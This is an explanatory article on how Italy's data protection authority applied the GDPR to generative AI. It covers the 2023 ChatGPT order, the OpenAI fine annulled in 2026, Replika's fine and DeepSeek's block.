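# Italy's data protection authority and generative AI: OpenAI, Replika, DeepSeek and the dispute over its board

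## The authority, its powers and the 2023 order against ChatGPT

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante) is Italy's data protection authority, an independent public body in Rome that supervises how companies and public offices use information about identifiable people. The main law it enforces is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, in force since 2018. Since early 2023 it has applied that law to generative AI, systems that produce text, images or sound on request. Its first order against ChatGPT led the chatbot's maker, OpenAI, to withdraw it from Italy for about four weeks. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million (a court annulled the fine in March 2026), fined the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, and ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. A syndicated factbox on the site of the radio station Kat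 Country 98.9 describes the Garante as intervening more often than similar bodies in many other EU countries, which is a fair description of its record on AI.

All of these measures rest on privacy law. The EU now also has an AI Act, but Italy has assigned most of the Act's enforcement to other agencies.

### The board

Parliament created the authority, which publishes under the name Garante Privacy, with a law of 31 December 1996, according to the *English section* of its website. A four-member board runs it with the support of permanent staff. According to a Parlamento italiano paper on the authority, the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate each elect two members by "limited vote", in which each parliamentarian votes for fewer candidates than there are seats. This makes it harder for a majority to take both seats. Members serve seven years and cannot serve again, so they don't need to court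 anyone for reappointment, though the parties still pick them. The members choose the president and vice-president from among themselves.

The board that made the AI decisions was elected on 14 July 2020 and took office on 29 July, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Italian Data Protection Authority functions and composition in 2025*. Its president is the jurist Pasquale Stanzione and its vice-president is Ginevra Cerrina Feroni; the other two members were Agostino Ghiglia and Guido Scorza. All four took part in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which set the terms for ChatGPT's return, and its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which fined OpenAI. The board's term ends in 2027, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *2025 annual report of the Italian Data Protection Authority* (2026).

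### Controllers, legal bases and the one-stop-shop

The GDPR puts most of its duties on the controller, the company or body that decides why and how to use personal data. The Garante treated OpenAI as the controller for ChatGPT. A controller needs a legal basis for each use it makes of the data, and Article 6 of the GDPR lists six. Three of them are relevant to chatbots. Consent is the free and informed agreement of the person concerned. Contract covers the data a company needs to deliver what its customer signed up for. Legitimate interest covers a purpose of the company's own, unless the rights of the people affected outweigh it, and those people may object.

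Training a language model fits badly into this scheme. Much of the text comes from the open web and concerns people who never dealt with the developer, so the developer has no contract with them and no practical way to ask them all for consent. That leaves legitimate interest as the only legal basis that might apply.

Which country's authority can act depends on where a company makes its decisions about Europeans' data. The GDPR applies even to companies with no presence in the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour, as the law firm DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Italy* explains. If a Californian company runs a chatbot for all of Europe from San Francisco, the Italian, French and Polish authorities can each open a case against it, and each can block it or fine it. If the company then sets up an office in Dublin that takes the real decisions about Europeans'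 data, the one-stop-shop rule applies, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (the Irish DPC) becomes lead authority for the company's cross-border use of data. The Irish DPC investigates and drafts a decision, and the other authorities concerned may object to the draft. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute. In exceptional circumstances, the Garante can still impose measures on Italian territory for up to three months.

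In March 2023 OpenAI had no office in the Union, only a designated representative, according to a notice on the Garante's website included in a mailing-list message by the lawyer Blengino (2023). A representative is a contact point, and having one does not trigger the one-stop-shop. The Irish DPC became OpenAI's lead authority on 15 February 2024, after the Garante had opened its ChatGPT case but before it decided on the fine.

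### From a letter to a fine

The Garante's mildest tool is the request for information. On 4 April 2023, for example, it asked OpenAI how ChatGPT worked, what the company told people about their data, how it kept out children under 13, and what had happened in a recent data leak. But a company that ignores such a request risks a fine in the GDPR's upper bracket, as the board reminded OpenAI in the order of 11 April.

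The next measure is a warning, in which the board tells a company that something it plans to do will probably break the GDPR. The board issues a reprimand for a breach that has already happened. An order to comply, under Article 58(2)(d), goes further and requires the company to change specific things by specific dates. A limitation order, under Article 58(2)(f), is stronger still and restricts or stops the use of personal data. The press calls it a block or a ban, and for an online service the effect is often the same.

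An internal regulation of 2000 lets the president issue a limitation order in urgent cases without waiting for the board to meet. The order lapses unless the full board confirms it within a month, Il Foglio (2023) reported.

The maximum fine for the most serious breaches, including processing personal data without a legal basis, is €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 166(7) of Italy's privacy code, the Garante can also make an offender pay for a public information campaign about data protection, a measure the GDPR does not list. The campaign costs less than a large fine but requires the company to tell the public about the rights at issue.

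Anyone subject to a decision by the authority can challenge it in an ordinary civil court, whereas challenges to many other Italian regulators go to the administrative courts. The deadline is thirty days from notification, or sixty for a party abroad.

### ChatGPT, March to September 2023

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed users the titles of other people's conversations instead of their own. OpenAI confirmed the leak and said strangers might also have seen names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of ChatGPT Plus subscribers' payment cards. The Garante read about the leak in the press and opened an investigation on its own initiative.

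Order no. 112, which Stanzione signed alone on 30 March, rested on four findings, none of which concerned the leak. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) sets them out. OpenAI gave no proper notice to the people whose data it collected. It had no legal basis for using those data to train its models. ChatGPT's answers about people did not always match the facts, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate data. OpenAI also did nothing to check users' ages, although its terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over.

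The order took effect the moment OpenAI received it and gave the company twenty days to reply. Formally, it limited the processing of data about people in Italy. But a chatbot cannot answer someone without processing what that person types, so OpenAI blocked Italian users. The Garante had already used the same power against Replika that February, although Il Foglio called the OpenAI decision the first of its kind.

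Some Italian lawyers disliked the procedure as much as the result. In a message that Benedetto (2023) quoted on the mailing list of Nexa, a Turin internet research centre, Carlo Blengino objected that the president had acted without the board and that the order gave no reasons for such extraordinary urgency. The board dealt with the first complaint by confirming the order on 8 April, nine days after it was issued. Its confirmation could do less to answer the second, since ChatGPT had been open to the public since the previous November and none of the four findings depended on the March leak. Blengino also called such emergency measures useless and ineffective. That criticism looks weaker in hindsight, because OpenAI asked for a meeting on 3 April, its managers spoke to the board by video on 5 April, and within a few more days it was offering changes and asking the Garante to withdraw the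 order.

On 11 April the board set nine conditions. It would suspend the limitation order if OpenAI met the first seven by 30 April; the other two had later deadlines. Several conditions required tools that let people object to the use of their data or have false statements about themselves corrected, or erased where correction was technically impossible. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy, although the company could say only that it was still researching how to correct false statements. Four subjects from the list came up again in the case that led to the fine.

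The privacy notice had to explain the training to everyone whose data was used in it, whether or not they were users. New users had to be able to read the notice on their data before registering. OpenAI published a policy on training and put links on its home, log-in and registration pages.

The board told OpenAI to stop relying on contract as its legal basis for training on users' data and to choose between consent and legitimate interest. OpenAI chose legitimate interest and offered an opt-out form. The board had left the choice to the company's own assessment and kept its investigation open, so this did not amount to Italian approval of legitimate interest as a basis for training.

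The Garante required OpenAI to introduce age checks in two stages. The first, due by 30 April, was an age gate, which asks for a date of birth but does not verify it. The board had called for a gate that would filter out minors, but OpenAI's turned away children under 13 and let in anyone from 13 to 17 who confirmed that a parent had agreed. For the second stage, real age verification, OpenAI had to submit a plan by 31 May and start carrying it out by 30 September. It sent five possible methods, including Italy's public digital identity system and credit card checks, and pointed out that Europe had no common position on age verification. The Garante declined to pick one and told the company that the choice was its own responsibility. On 29 September OpenAI named Yoti, an outside firm that would check identity documents or estimate a user's age from a selfie. The selfie estimates had an average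 error of 1.79 years, which can change the result for a twelve-year-old.

The media campaign went worst. The board wanted it on radio and television, in newspapers and online by 15 May, with the content agreed with the Garante in advance. On 15 May OpenAI presented a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati; paid space in *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*; a web page; and a video it hoped to make with the Garante. Three days later the Garante objected strongly that OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it. OpenAI then proposed messages on national television and radio. In June the Garante replied that the plans for newspapers and television fell below its expectations, and refused to let the campaign use its logo.

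### Who enforces the AI Act in Italy

The EU's AI Act of 2024 resembles product-safety law more than it resembles the GDPR. It sorts AI systems by risk, sets requirements for the high-risk ones, and has each member state name authorities to check them. Recital 157, quoted in Cappai (2025), leaves the powers and independence of privacy regulators unchanged, so the Garante needs no role under the AI Act to proceed against a chatbot.

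It did not get much of one. Italy's national AI law, which appears in the official gazette as Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), gives the leading roles to two agencies closer to the government, the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN). Article 20 names both and preserves the Garante's existing powers, as the record of the debate in the Senato della Repubblica (2025) shows. The details were left to an implementing decree. The cabinet gave a draft its preliminary approval in June 2026, and the text reached the Senate on 3 July as Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). The draft divides the work like this:

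| Body | Role under the draft decree |
|---|---|
| AgID | Approves and monitors the organisations that certify AI systems |
| ACN | General market supervision, inspections, national register of high-risk systems |
| Bank of Italy, CONSOB (securities), IVASS (insurance) | High-risk AI in lending, banking and credit services |
| Garante | High-risk AI in law enforcement, border management, justice and democratic processes |

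The European Commission's AI Office also keeps its own powers. Article 74(8) of the AI Act leaves Italy little choice about giving the Garante the powers in its row. Those powers don't cover an ordinary consumer chatbot, so the Garante can act against one only under the GDPR. This division is not always clear in practice. When the Garante blocked the "undressing" service ClothOff in October 2025, it cited the AI Act's recitals on labelling AI-generated images, although Italy had given the ACN the power to punish breaches of that Act, as Liguori and Ciapparelli (2025) point out in *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff*.

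Parliament and government consult the Garante on laws that affect data protection. On 14 July 2026 it issued *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), a favourable opinion on the draft decree, subject to four conditions. Three members took part, and Scorza was not among them. The conditions included giving the Garante the power to issue guidelines in its own field, which the draft gave only to the other authorities. The board also wanted its usual procedure for fines to apply, including the rule on where the money goes. It asked to take part in Italy's "sandbox", a supervised space for testing new AI systems, whenever a project uses personal data, and noted that the AI Act already requires this.

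The remaining condition is about liability. The Garante would also certify whether some of the systems it supervises meet the AI Act's requirements. The board asked whether the State directly or an insurer would be liable for mistakes in certification. In his evidence to the Chamber of Deputies the same month, *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, Stanzione (2026) preferred the State.

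Stanzione also told the deputies that making the Garante the general market supervisor would have simplified matters and reduced paperwork. As head of the agency he had an interest in saying so, but he had a point, because a company whose chatbot handles personal data in Italy now answers to the ACN under one law and to the Garante under another. The draft provides no new funds for any of these tasks, and Stanzione complained of a "dramatic disproportion" between the Garante's workload and its staff, which he called very small even compared with the staffs of its counterparts in other member states.

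## The fine on OpenAI and the ruling that annulled it

The Garante kept its investigation open after ChatGPT returned to Italy in April 2023. On 26 January 2024 it sent OpenAI a formal list of charges. OpenAI answered in writing in March, and its representatives attended a hearing in Rome in April. On 2 November 2024 the board adopted decision no. 755, which fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante announced the decision on 20 December. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the entire decision without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

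The decision dealt mainly with OpenAI's conduct up to 30 March 2023, the day of the emergency order. OpenAI argued that the GDPR did not yet apply when it released ChatGPT as a free research preview on 30 November 2022, and became relevant only once people in Europe discovered the service and began using it. The board replied that the GDPR's application depended on the company's own offer, and that a free, simple website open to the whole world is an offer to Europeans too. It also pointed out that OpenAI and its outside lawyers had started on their European privacy paperwork by 11 January 2023. The board therefore treated the GDPR as applying from 30 November 2022.

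### The five findings

The board decided that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis for model training in time. It did not decide that OpenAI had no valid basis. Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes the controller responsible for demonstrating compliance, and EDPB guidelines require the controller to identify a legal basis before it starts using the data.

OpenAI said it had relied on legitimate interest for training and on contract for running the service. Its evidence was an impact assessment, first drafted on 24 February 2023, and an undated written assessment of its legitimate interest, which it handed over only when the Garante asked for it. OpenAI later said it had first drafted the second document on 24 February too, almost three months after the launch. It also cited its privacy policy of 14 March 2023, which mentioned legitimate interests in developing its services. The board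 found the policy too late and too vague, because it did not explain what those interests were, and people who don't know that can hardly object. The board left the bigger question of whether legitimate interest can justify the training at all to the Irish DPC.

The second finding also concerned the privacy policy. It was available only in English, and new users reached the link to it only after they had started entering their data. The policy covered what OpenAI did with people's data when they used the service, but not its use of data for training, and it contained no information for non-users. In its defence, OpenAI cited a pop-up warning that trainers might review conversations to improve its systems, and more than 170 posts, research papers and articles it had published since 2016. The board answered that few people would understand "improving the service" to mean training a language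 model on their conversations. It also saw no reason why an ordinary person would look for information about their own data in research papers, especially those of a company that said ChatGPT's popularity had surprised it.

OpenAI argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires age verification, and that the GDPR's rule on children's consent (Article 8) applies only to companies that rely on consent. The board accepted the second point and dropped the Article 8 charge. But OpenAI relied on contract instead, and a controller that does so must be able to show that the contract is valid. OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but the sign-up process did not check for it, so OpenAI could not show that its contracts with teenagers were valid. The board found a breach of Articles 24 and 25(1), which require suitable safeguards from the design stage. This reasoning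 is clever, but it makes a child-protection problem depend on contract law and leaves open how strict a check has to be.

The simplest finding concerned the data leak of 20 March 2023. OpenAI reported the leak to the Irish DPC on 23 March, within the 72-hour limit, and listed 440 potentially affected users in Italy in a breakdown by country. It assumed that the DPC would inform the other authorities. But OpenAI had no establishment in Ireland until it founded its Irish company the next day. The board held that, without the one-stop-shop, OpenAI had to notify every authority whose residents the leak affected, including the Garante.

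The last finding concerned the media campaign of May 2023. OpenAI said it had acted in good faith, with about five weeks' notice and no marketing department, and had at worst misread the order. The board still objected that OpenAI had not agreed the content with it. It also considered the campaign too short and the choice of media too limited to reach the public, especially non-users, who had no other way of learning that OpenAI was training on their data.

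### How the fine adds up

The board treated the first three violations as a single course of conduct because they arose from the same launch. For linked violations, Article 83(3) of the GDPR caps the total fine at the maximum for the most serious one, which here was the failure to inform people. OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023 was about $1.03 billion, or €948 million, so the cap was 4% of that, roughly €38 million. The board imposed a separate fine for each of the other two violations.

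| Violation | Date on which the Garante considered it complete | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| No documented legal basis, poor information, no age verification | 30 November 2022 | €9,000,000 |
| Leak not notified to the Garante | 23 March 2023 | €320,000 |
| Media campaign not properly carried out | 15 May 2023 | €5,680,000 |
| Total (1.58% of 2023 turnover) | | €15,000,000 |

The board rated the three linked violations as highly serious. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and the training data might include information about anyone in the country who was mentioned on the open web. The board gave the leak a low rating because it affected few people and involved ordinary data, and because OpenAI fixed it quickly and notified an authority, although it was the wrong one.

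OpenAI also argued that it was not at fault. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice had ruled that an authority may fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach, and OpenAI said it had never planned to run a mass consumer service. The board called the negligence serious. It said that a company must comply before it starts using people's data, whether or not the product succeeds, and that OpenAI's admission that it had turned to the GDPR after ChatGPT took off proved negligence. It treated the changes OpenAI had made since, including the new privacy notices and the age gate, as mitigating factors.

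After listing these factors, the decision states the three sums without giving starting amounts or percentages. This makes it hard to tell why the fine for a badly coordinated publicity campaign was almost eighteen times the fine for an unreported data leak, and well over a third of the total.

OpenAI called the fine disproportionate. It told the Associated Press that the fine was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy during the period, according to Dataconomy's *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT* (2024). That comparison has limited legal force, since the GDPR sets its ceilings by worldwide turnover. Theodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, questioned the fine on other grounds. In Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), he noted that it came close to the €20 million penalty against Clearview AI, a company notorious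 for mass biometric surveillance. But he thought the findings themselves were "difficult to contest on the merits".

The campaign order was the Garante's second attempt, after one in 2023 failed. OpenAI had sixty days to submit a plan for the same media as in 2023, and the Garante again had to approve the content in advance. The campaign had to explain how OpenAI collects data for training and how people can object or have their data erased. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, this was the first time the Garante had used this power.

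OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half the fine, €7.5 million, within sixty days. It went to court instead.

### Completed and continuing violations

By November 2024 the Irish DPC had been OpenAI's lead authority for more than eight months, so the board had to explain why it was still deciding the case. It relied on the EDPB's Opinion 8/2019, which covers cases in which a company creates or moves its main establishment while proceedings are under way. The board read the opinion as applying only to continuing violations, meaning a single act or omission that goes on over time or a series of similar acts by the company. On this reading, violations that ended before 15 February 2024 stayed with the authority that was competent when they happened.

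On that basis the board kept the five violations above and referred a sixth charge to Ireland, that ChatGPT produces false statements about people. OpenAI had told the Garante that no language model can be completely accurate, that it warned users of this, and that a November 2023 study had found its models had the lowest rate of invented answers among the main services. The board cited a 2024 report by the EDPB's ChatGPT task force, which concluded that such warnings are useful but do not exempt a company from the duty of accuracy. Since OpenAI was still working on the problem, the board classed the violation as continuing and left the case to Ireland. Chiara (2025), in a report for the *European Data Protection Law Review*, lists accuracy and Article 8 among the violations found, but the board did not rule against OpenAI on either.

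The classification is open to question. In its decision, the Garante dated the three linked violations to a single day, 30 November 2022, and described them as not continuing. But when it assessed their seriousness, it said they had lasted four months and ended because of the emergency order. A privacy policy that leaves out the training looks like a clear continuing violation, because people remain misinformed until the company rewrites it. OpenAI made this its second ground of appeal. The Garante could still have answered that even a violation lasting four months had ended long before February 2024.

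### The judgment

OpenAI's appeal had ten grounds, from the Garante's competence to the size of the fine. On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million, which it did in May. Filing the appeal had already suspended the campaign order automatically. The judge, Damiana Colla, heard the final arguments on 18 March 2026 and annulled the decision the same day, in judgment no. 4153/2026. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reported that the reasons became public on 28 May.

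In those reasons, Tribunale di Roma (2026) upheld the first ground, competence, and did not examine the other nine. WSGR, a law firm that represented OpenAI, announced that its client had prevailed. The ruling did annul both the fine and the campaign order, but the court did not decide whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The judge made each side bear its own costs, partly because the questions were new.

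The GDPR doesn't specify what happens if a company acquires a lead authority halfway through a case. The judge filled the gap with Opinion 8/2019, which the EDPB adopted at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. The opinion isn't binding law, but the judge treated it as an authoritative guide. According to the opinion, when a company from outside Europe creates its main establishment in a European country during a case, "any" pending case passes to that country's authority, which continues it together with the other authorities.

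A change of establishment moves a case to another authority only if it happens before the final decision. The EDPB chose this cut-off because anyone can verify it, and because it lowers the risk that two authorities, or none, will see themselves as the lead. The judge accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its sanctions procedure in January 2024, but held that, because it had not finished by 15 February, it should then have handed the whole case to the Irish authority.

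The Garante based its distinction between completed and continuing violations on paragraph 16 of the opinion, where the EDPB describes the issues as relating "mainly" to continuing ones. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that the EDPB was describing the usual case, since a violation that lasts for years is more likely to overlap with a change of establishment than one that is over in a day. This is a fair reading of "mainly", but the EDPB adds in the same paragraph that, for such a change to occur, the company must commit the violations over a certain length of time. The judge took this as an explanation of "mainly", although it could equally support the Garante.

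Her practical argument is stronger. If competence depended on the type of violation, a court would have to examine the substance of each charge to decide whether the authority could bring it. Lawyers often disagree about whether a violation is continuing, and a single investigation could be split between two authorities, as this one was.

Both sides also invoked the rule that the law in force at the time governs an act, but they disagreed about which time mattered. OpenAI argued that it was November 2024, when the board adopted its decision. The Garante argued that it was the time of the violations, when OpenAI had no lead authority. The judge considered the Garante's use of the rule irrelevant, because the rule deals with changes in the law. The law had stayed the same here, but the facts had changed because OpenAI now had an Irish establishment.

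The judge then found that the case met none of the exceptions that let a national authority act despite the one-stop-shop. One covers cases that concern only an establishment in the authority's own country or substantially affect only people there. Another allows urgent provisional measures, and a third applies when the lead authority declines to take the case.

The judge also relied on the fact that other European authorities had passed their OpenAI files to the Irish authority, and on two rulings of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court. Those rulings recognised the Garante's power over companies with some presence in Italy, which OpenAI lacked. Her use of them seems inconsistent with her acceptance that the Garante had lawfully opened the case against OpenAI, which it could not have done if it could act only against companies with an Italian presence.

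### The dispute over the ruling

The most detailed criticism comes from *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), by Christakis and the Italian data protection lawyer Giulio Monga. The paper argues that the judge showed how the Garante lost its competence but not how the Irish DPC could have gained it. A lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT before it had one in Ireland. The clearest example is the data leak, which OpenAI had to report by 23 March 2023, a day before its Irish company legally existed. The Irish DPC can't punish OpenAI for missing that deadline, so if the Garante may not either, no authority can. The EDPB had chosen its cut-off partly to avoid such a result.

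They also worry that other developers from outside Europe could learn from the case to launch without an office there, wait for national authorities to open cases, and then set up in the country of their choice before any authority reaches a decision. Their example is DeepSeek, which has no establishment in the EU and faces investigations by about a dozen authorities. If it acquired an establishment there a month before the first fine, every pending case would end. Because they consider the law unsettled, they suggest that the EU Court of Justice may have to decide.

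Christakis and Monga go too far when they write that the court erased the distinction between finished and continuing violations without examining it, since the judge gave several reasons for not letting competence depend on it. Their main point still holds, because the judge did not discuss whether the GDPR gives the new lead authority the power to finish a transferred case. The EDPB's opinion says that such a case "will continue" under that authority, which suggests that the EDPB expected it to be able to finish the case, but an opinion cannot grant powers that the GDPR withholds.

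ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) defends the ruling. The law firm grants that the Garante's position had its own logic, but it prefers a test based on a date to one based on the nature of each violation, because a date lets companies and authorities know in advance who is in charge. It considers the behaviour of the other authorities worth "more than a thousand arguments", since they faced the same company and the same change of establishment and sent their files to Ireland. In the firm's view, the case has only moved to a different authority.

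The court's reading of Opinion 8/2019 is probably better than the Garante's. The opinion refers to any pending case and sets a single cut-off, while the Garante had to base its exception on one qualified sentence. A single judge at first instance could not settle for the whole EU whether the opinion is right about violations that ended before the company had any establishment in Europe. The Garante's timing did not help its case either, since it sent OpenAI the charges ten months after the emergency order and only twenty days before the Irish DPC became lead authority.

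### The appeal and the Irish file

After the ruling, the Garante removed decision no. 755 from its website. In a notice, it described the removal as temporary and gave the judgment as the reason. PPC Land wrote in June 2026 that the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) lists no appeal after the annulment, but it also omits the suspension of March 2025, so it is weak evidence that no appeal was filed.

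The Garante sent the Irish DPC at least part of the Italian file, namely the accuracy charge and the question of legitimate interest. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, only the Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period by March 2026. Three months later, ADVANT Nctm wrote that the Irish DPC would "presumably" deal with the remaining charges.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's record on AI suggests that it may prefer negotiation to fines. In June 2024 it got Meta to pause plans to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and better ways to object. In August 2024 it went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both cases concerned training that a company was planning or still carrying out, so the regulator could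 still win changes. There is little left to negotiate over an unreported leak in 2023 or a privacy notice that OpenAI has since replaced.

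## Replika, DeepSeek and deepfake services

OpenAI escaped its fine because it had set up a base in Ireland before the Garante finished the case. In the cases against Replika and DeepSeek, the Garante found no proof of a base in the EU, so it did not have to defer to a lead authority. Getting such companies to comply is harder than establishing jurisdiction over them.

### Replika, 2023

Replika is a companion chatbot made by Luka Inc. of San Francisco. Users create a virtual friend, therapist, mentor or romantic partner and talk to it by text or voice. Luka presented it as a way to improve mood, reduce anxiety and practise socialising. These claims were likely to attract people who are lonely or unwell.

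On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before the ChatGPT order, Stanzione signed an urgent limitation order against Luka. The Garante had read press reports about Replika and run its own checks. Opening an account required only a name, an email address and a gender. The chatbot's replies could be sexually explicit, and it didn't block users who said they were under 18. Luka had twenty days to report what it was doing about this, according to the law firm Allen & Overy's *Garante restricts personal data processing by an AI chatbot*.

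Luka blocked the app and the website in Italy and spent the next four months trying to get the order lifted. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision that later fined the company, Luka twice asked the Garante to withdraw the order and attended a hearing on 31 May. In June it offered to end sexual conversations for users in Italy. It also proposed running a free version and a paid one with romantic content, and using the payment card as a further age check.

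On 22 June the board suspended the order on six conditions. Luka had to show people in Italy an updated privacy notice before they signed up, put an age gate on every registration page, and give users a simple way to exercise their rights. It also had to add a "cooling-off period" to stop a child turned away by the age gate from immediately trying again with a different birth date. The last two conditions required plans, one for keeping minors out and one for letting users flag inappropriate replies. On 14 July Luka reported that it had met all six.

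### The €5 million fine on Luka

The Garante sent Luka formal charges on 27 February 2024. Unlike OpenAI, Luka did not reply or ask for a hearing. On 10 April 2025 the board adopted decision no. 232, judging Replika as it had stood on 2 February 2023. It fined Luka €5 million, according to a Garante press release of 19 May.

The finding on legal basis closely resembles the one against OpenAI. Luka said in its privacy policy that it used data where necessary for the service, where the user had consented, or where "otherwise authorized" by law, but it did not connect any of these grounds to a particular use. In May 2023 Luka told the Garante that it relied on contract for running the chatbot and on legitimate interest for developing the model. Its evidence was an undated, unsigned impact assessment, so the board could not tell whether Luka had written it before or after the order. As with OpenAI,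 the board penalised the company for failing to prove that it had chosen a legal basis in time, and did not decide whether the basis was valid.

The privacy notice was only in English. It gave no storage periods and did not distinguish between running the chatbot and developing the model. It included a warning that children under 13 should not use the service, but did not mention that the service was for adults. Luka explained that a US law required the warning about under-13s.

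One of the board's objections to the notice is less convincing. According to the notice, by using Replika people consented to having their information transferred to the United States and stored there. The board called this misleading because Luka had said that it made no such transfers. But Luka had also said that it kept its data on Amazon's servers in the United States. It meant that, in the GDPR's sense, a company outside Europe does not "transfer" data that it collects directly from a user. An ordinary reader of the notice would have correctly understood where the conversations went.

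The board's argument on age checks was more direct than in the OpenAI case. It reasoned that a service for adults does not need children's data, so by letting children in, Luka had systematically collected more data than its purpose required. This breached the GDPR's data minimisation principle and the duty to build in safeguards from the design stage. The board added that foreign media had reported cases of self-harm linked to the chatbot, some of which had gone to court.

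The board dropped the charges under Articles 6, 7 and 8 about children's consent. It reasoned that because Replika was not offered to minors, Luka did not need a legal basis for processing that was presumed not to take place. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the finding just described, which depends on the processing having taken place.

Before adopting the decision, the Garante also tested the current version of Replika. Luka had by then repaired the section of its notice on legal bases, but the age checks were still easy to defeat:

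- A child who had signed up with a false birth date could later enter the real one in the "My Profile" section and keep using the service.
- The 24-hour cooling-off period did not work in a private browsing window. After a refusal, the user could register with another email address, even an invented one.
- The chatbot asked users to confirm their age only if they stated unambiguously that they were under 18. Luka had told the Garante in 2023 that it had a language-analysis system for this.

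Users could flag replies as inappropriate, but the testers could not find out what happened after they did. The board gave Luka thirty days to correct the age checks and the remaining faults in the notice, and sixty days to report back. Nearly two years had passed since Luka reported that it had met the conditions. The Garante could have found the first of these three faults much earlier, because it is the only one that takes no special skill or luck to discover.

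The board's calculation of the €5 million fine is not public. Luka went to court, and the Garante may not apply the additional penalty of publishing the fine order while the case is pending, so the online text omits the calculation. 2B Advice's *Replika massively violates GDPR* (2025), a consultancy's blog post, lists the aggravating factors as systematic disregard of basic duties, the large number of users, including minors, and the service's international reach, but gives no figures. *Key GDPR Fines in Mid-2025* (2025) puts the fine at half the legal maximum, which cannot be right, because the maximum is at least €20 million. The mistake may come from the settlement discount described in Enforcement Tracker's *Luka Inc*, under which Luka could have halved the fine by paying within sixty days.

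### The Dutch office and the open cases

In May 2023 Luka told the Garante that its only establishment in the EU was in the Netherlands, where employees took part in decisions about its language models and its use of personal data worldwide. This was the one defence that might have ended the case, because if it was true, the Dutch authority should have taken the lead.

The board did not believe Luka's claim that it had a Dutch office. No version of Replika's privacy policy or terms of service mentioned one, and the terms described Luka as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. Luka did not name the Dutch entity, so the Garante could not ask its Dutch counterpart to check. The board therefore treated Luka as a company without an EU establishment that offered its service to people in Italy. As proof that Luka had offered the service there, the board cited a letter of March 2023 in which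 the company said it had promptly blocked access from Italy.

This was reasonable on the evidence the board had. But Luka may be able to produce better evidence in court, and since March 2026 it can also cite the Rome judgment in OpenAI's favour, in which the court took a strict view of the one-stop-shop. In May 2026 the decision's web page still carried the notice that the challenge was pending, and there is no sign of a ruling since.

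The board left the lawfulness of Replika's training to a separate inquiry, which the Garante announced with the fine. The Garante asked Luka what kinds of data it had used to develop and train the model, how it had assessed the risks, and whether it had anonymised or pseudonymised the data. Luka had earlier said that it did not use personal data to develop the model, only reactions such as "like" or "offensive", satisfaction ratings, and snippets of conversation, which it shuffled after removing names, addresses and other identifiers. However, a snippet of an intimate conversation can still reveal who wrote it, and removing the identifiers is itself a use of personal data that needs a legal basis. The Garante does not appear to have published a result.

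### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, with millions of downloads within days. On 28 January the Garante wrote to the two Chinese companies behind it, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence and Beijing DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence. It asked what personal data they collected, from where, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored the data in China. According to Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* (2025), it also asked what they used to train the system and, if they gathered data from the web, what they told the people whose data they gathered.

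The companies answered the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. In a press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the Garante called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory". On 30 January the Garante's full board adopted order no. 33, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025).

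The board first had to show that the GDPR applied. It found that the website still worked and that registered users could log in, and concluded that the companies "unquestionably" offered the service to people in Italy. This argument is weak because a company must intend to offer its service to people in the EU, and having a website that people there can reach isn't enough, according to EDPB guidelines that the same board cited in its Replika decision ten weeks later. The companies' reply was better evidence, because they could remove the app from Italian stores only if they had been distributing it there.

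The order then lists the violations, most of them in a single sentence:

| GDPR provision | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Article 31 | The companies did not answer the main questions, and so failed to cooperate |
| Articles 12 to 14 | The privacy policy was only in English and incomplete |
| Article 6 | The policy did not give a legal basis for each use of the data |
| Chapter III | Without that information, people could not properly exercise their rights |
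| Article 32 | The companies stored the data in China, without the required safeguards |
| Article 27 | The companies had not appointed a representative in the EU |

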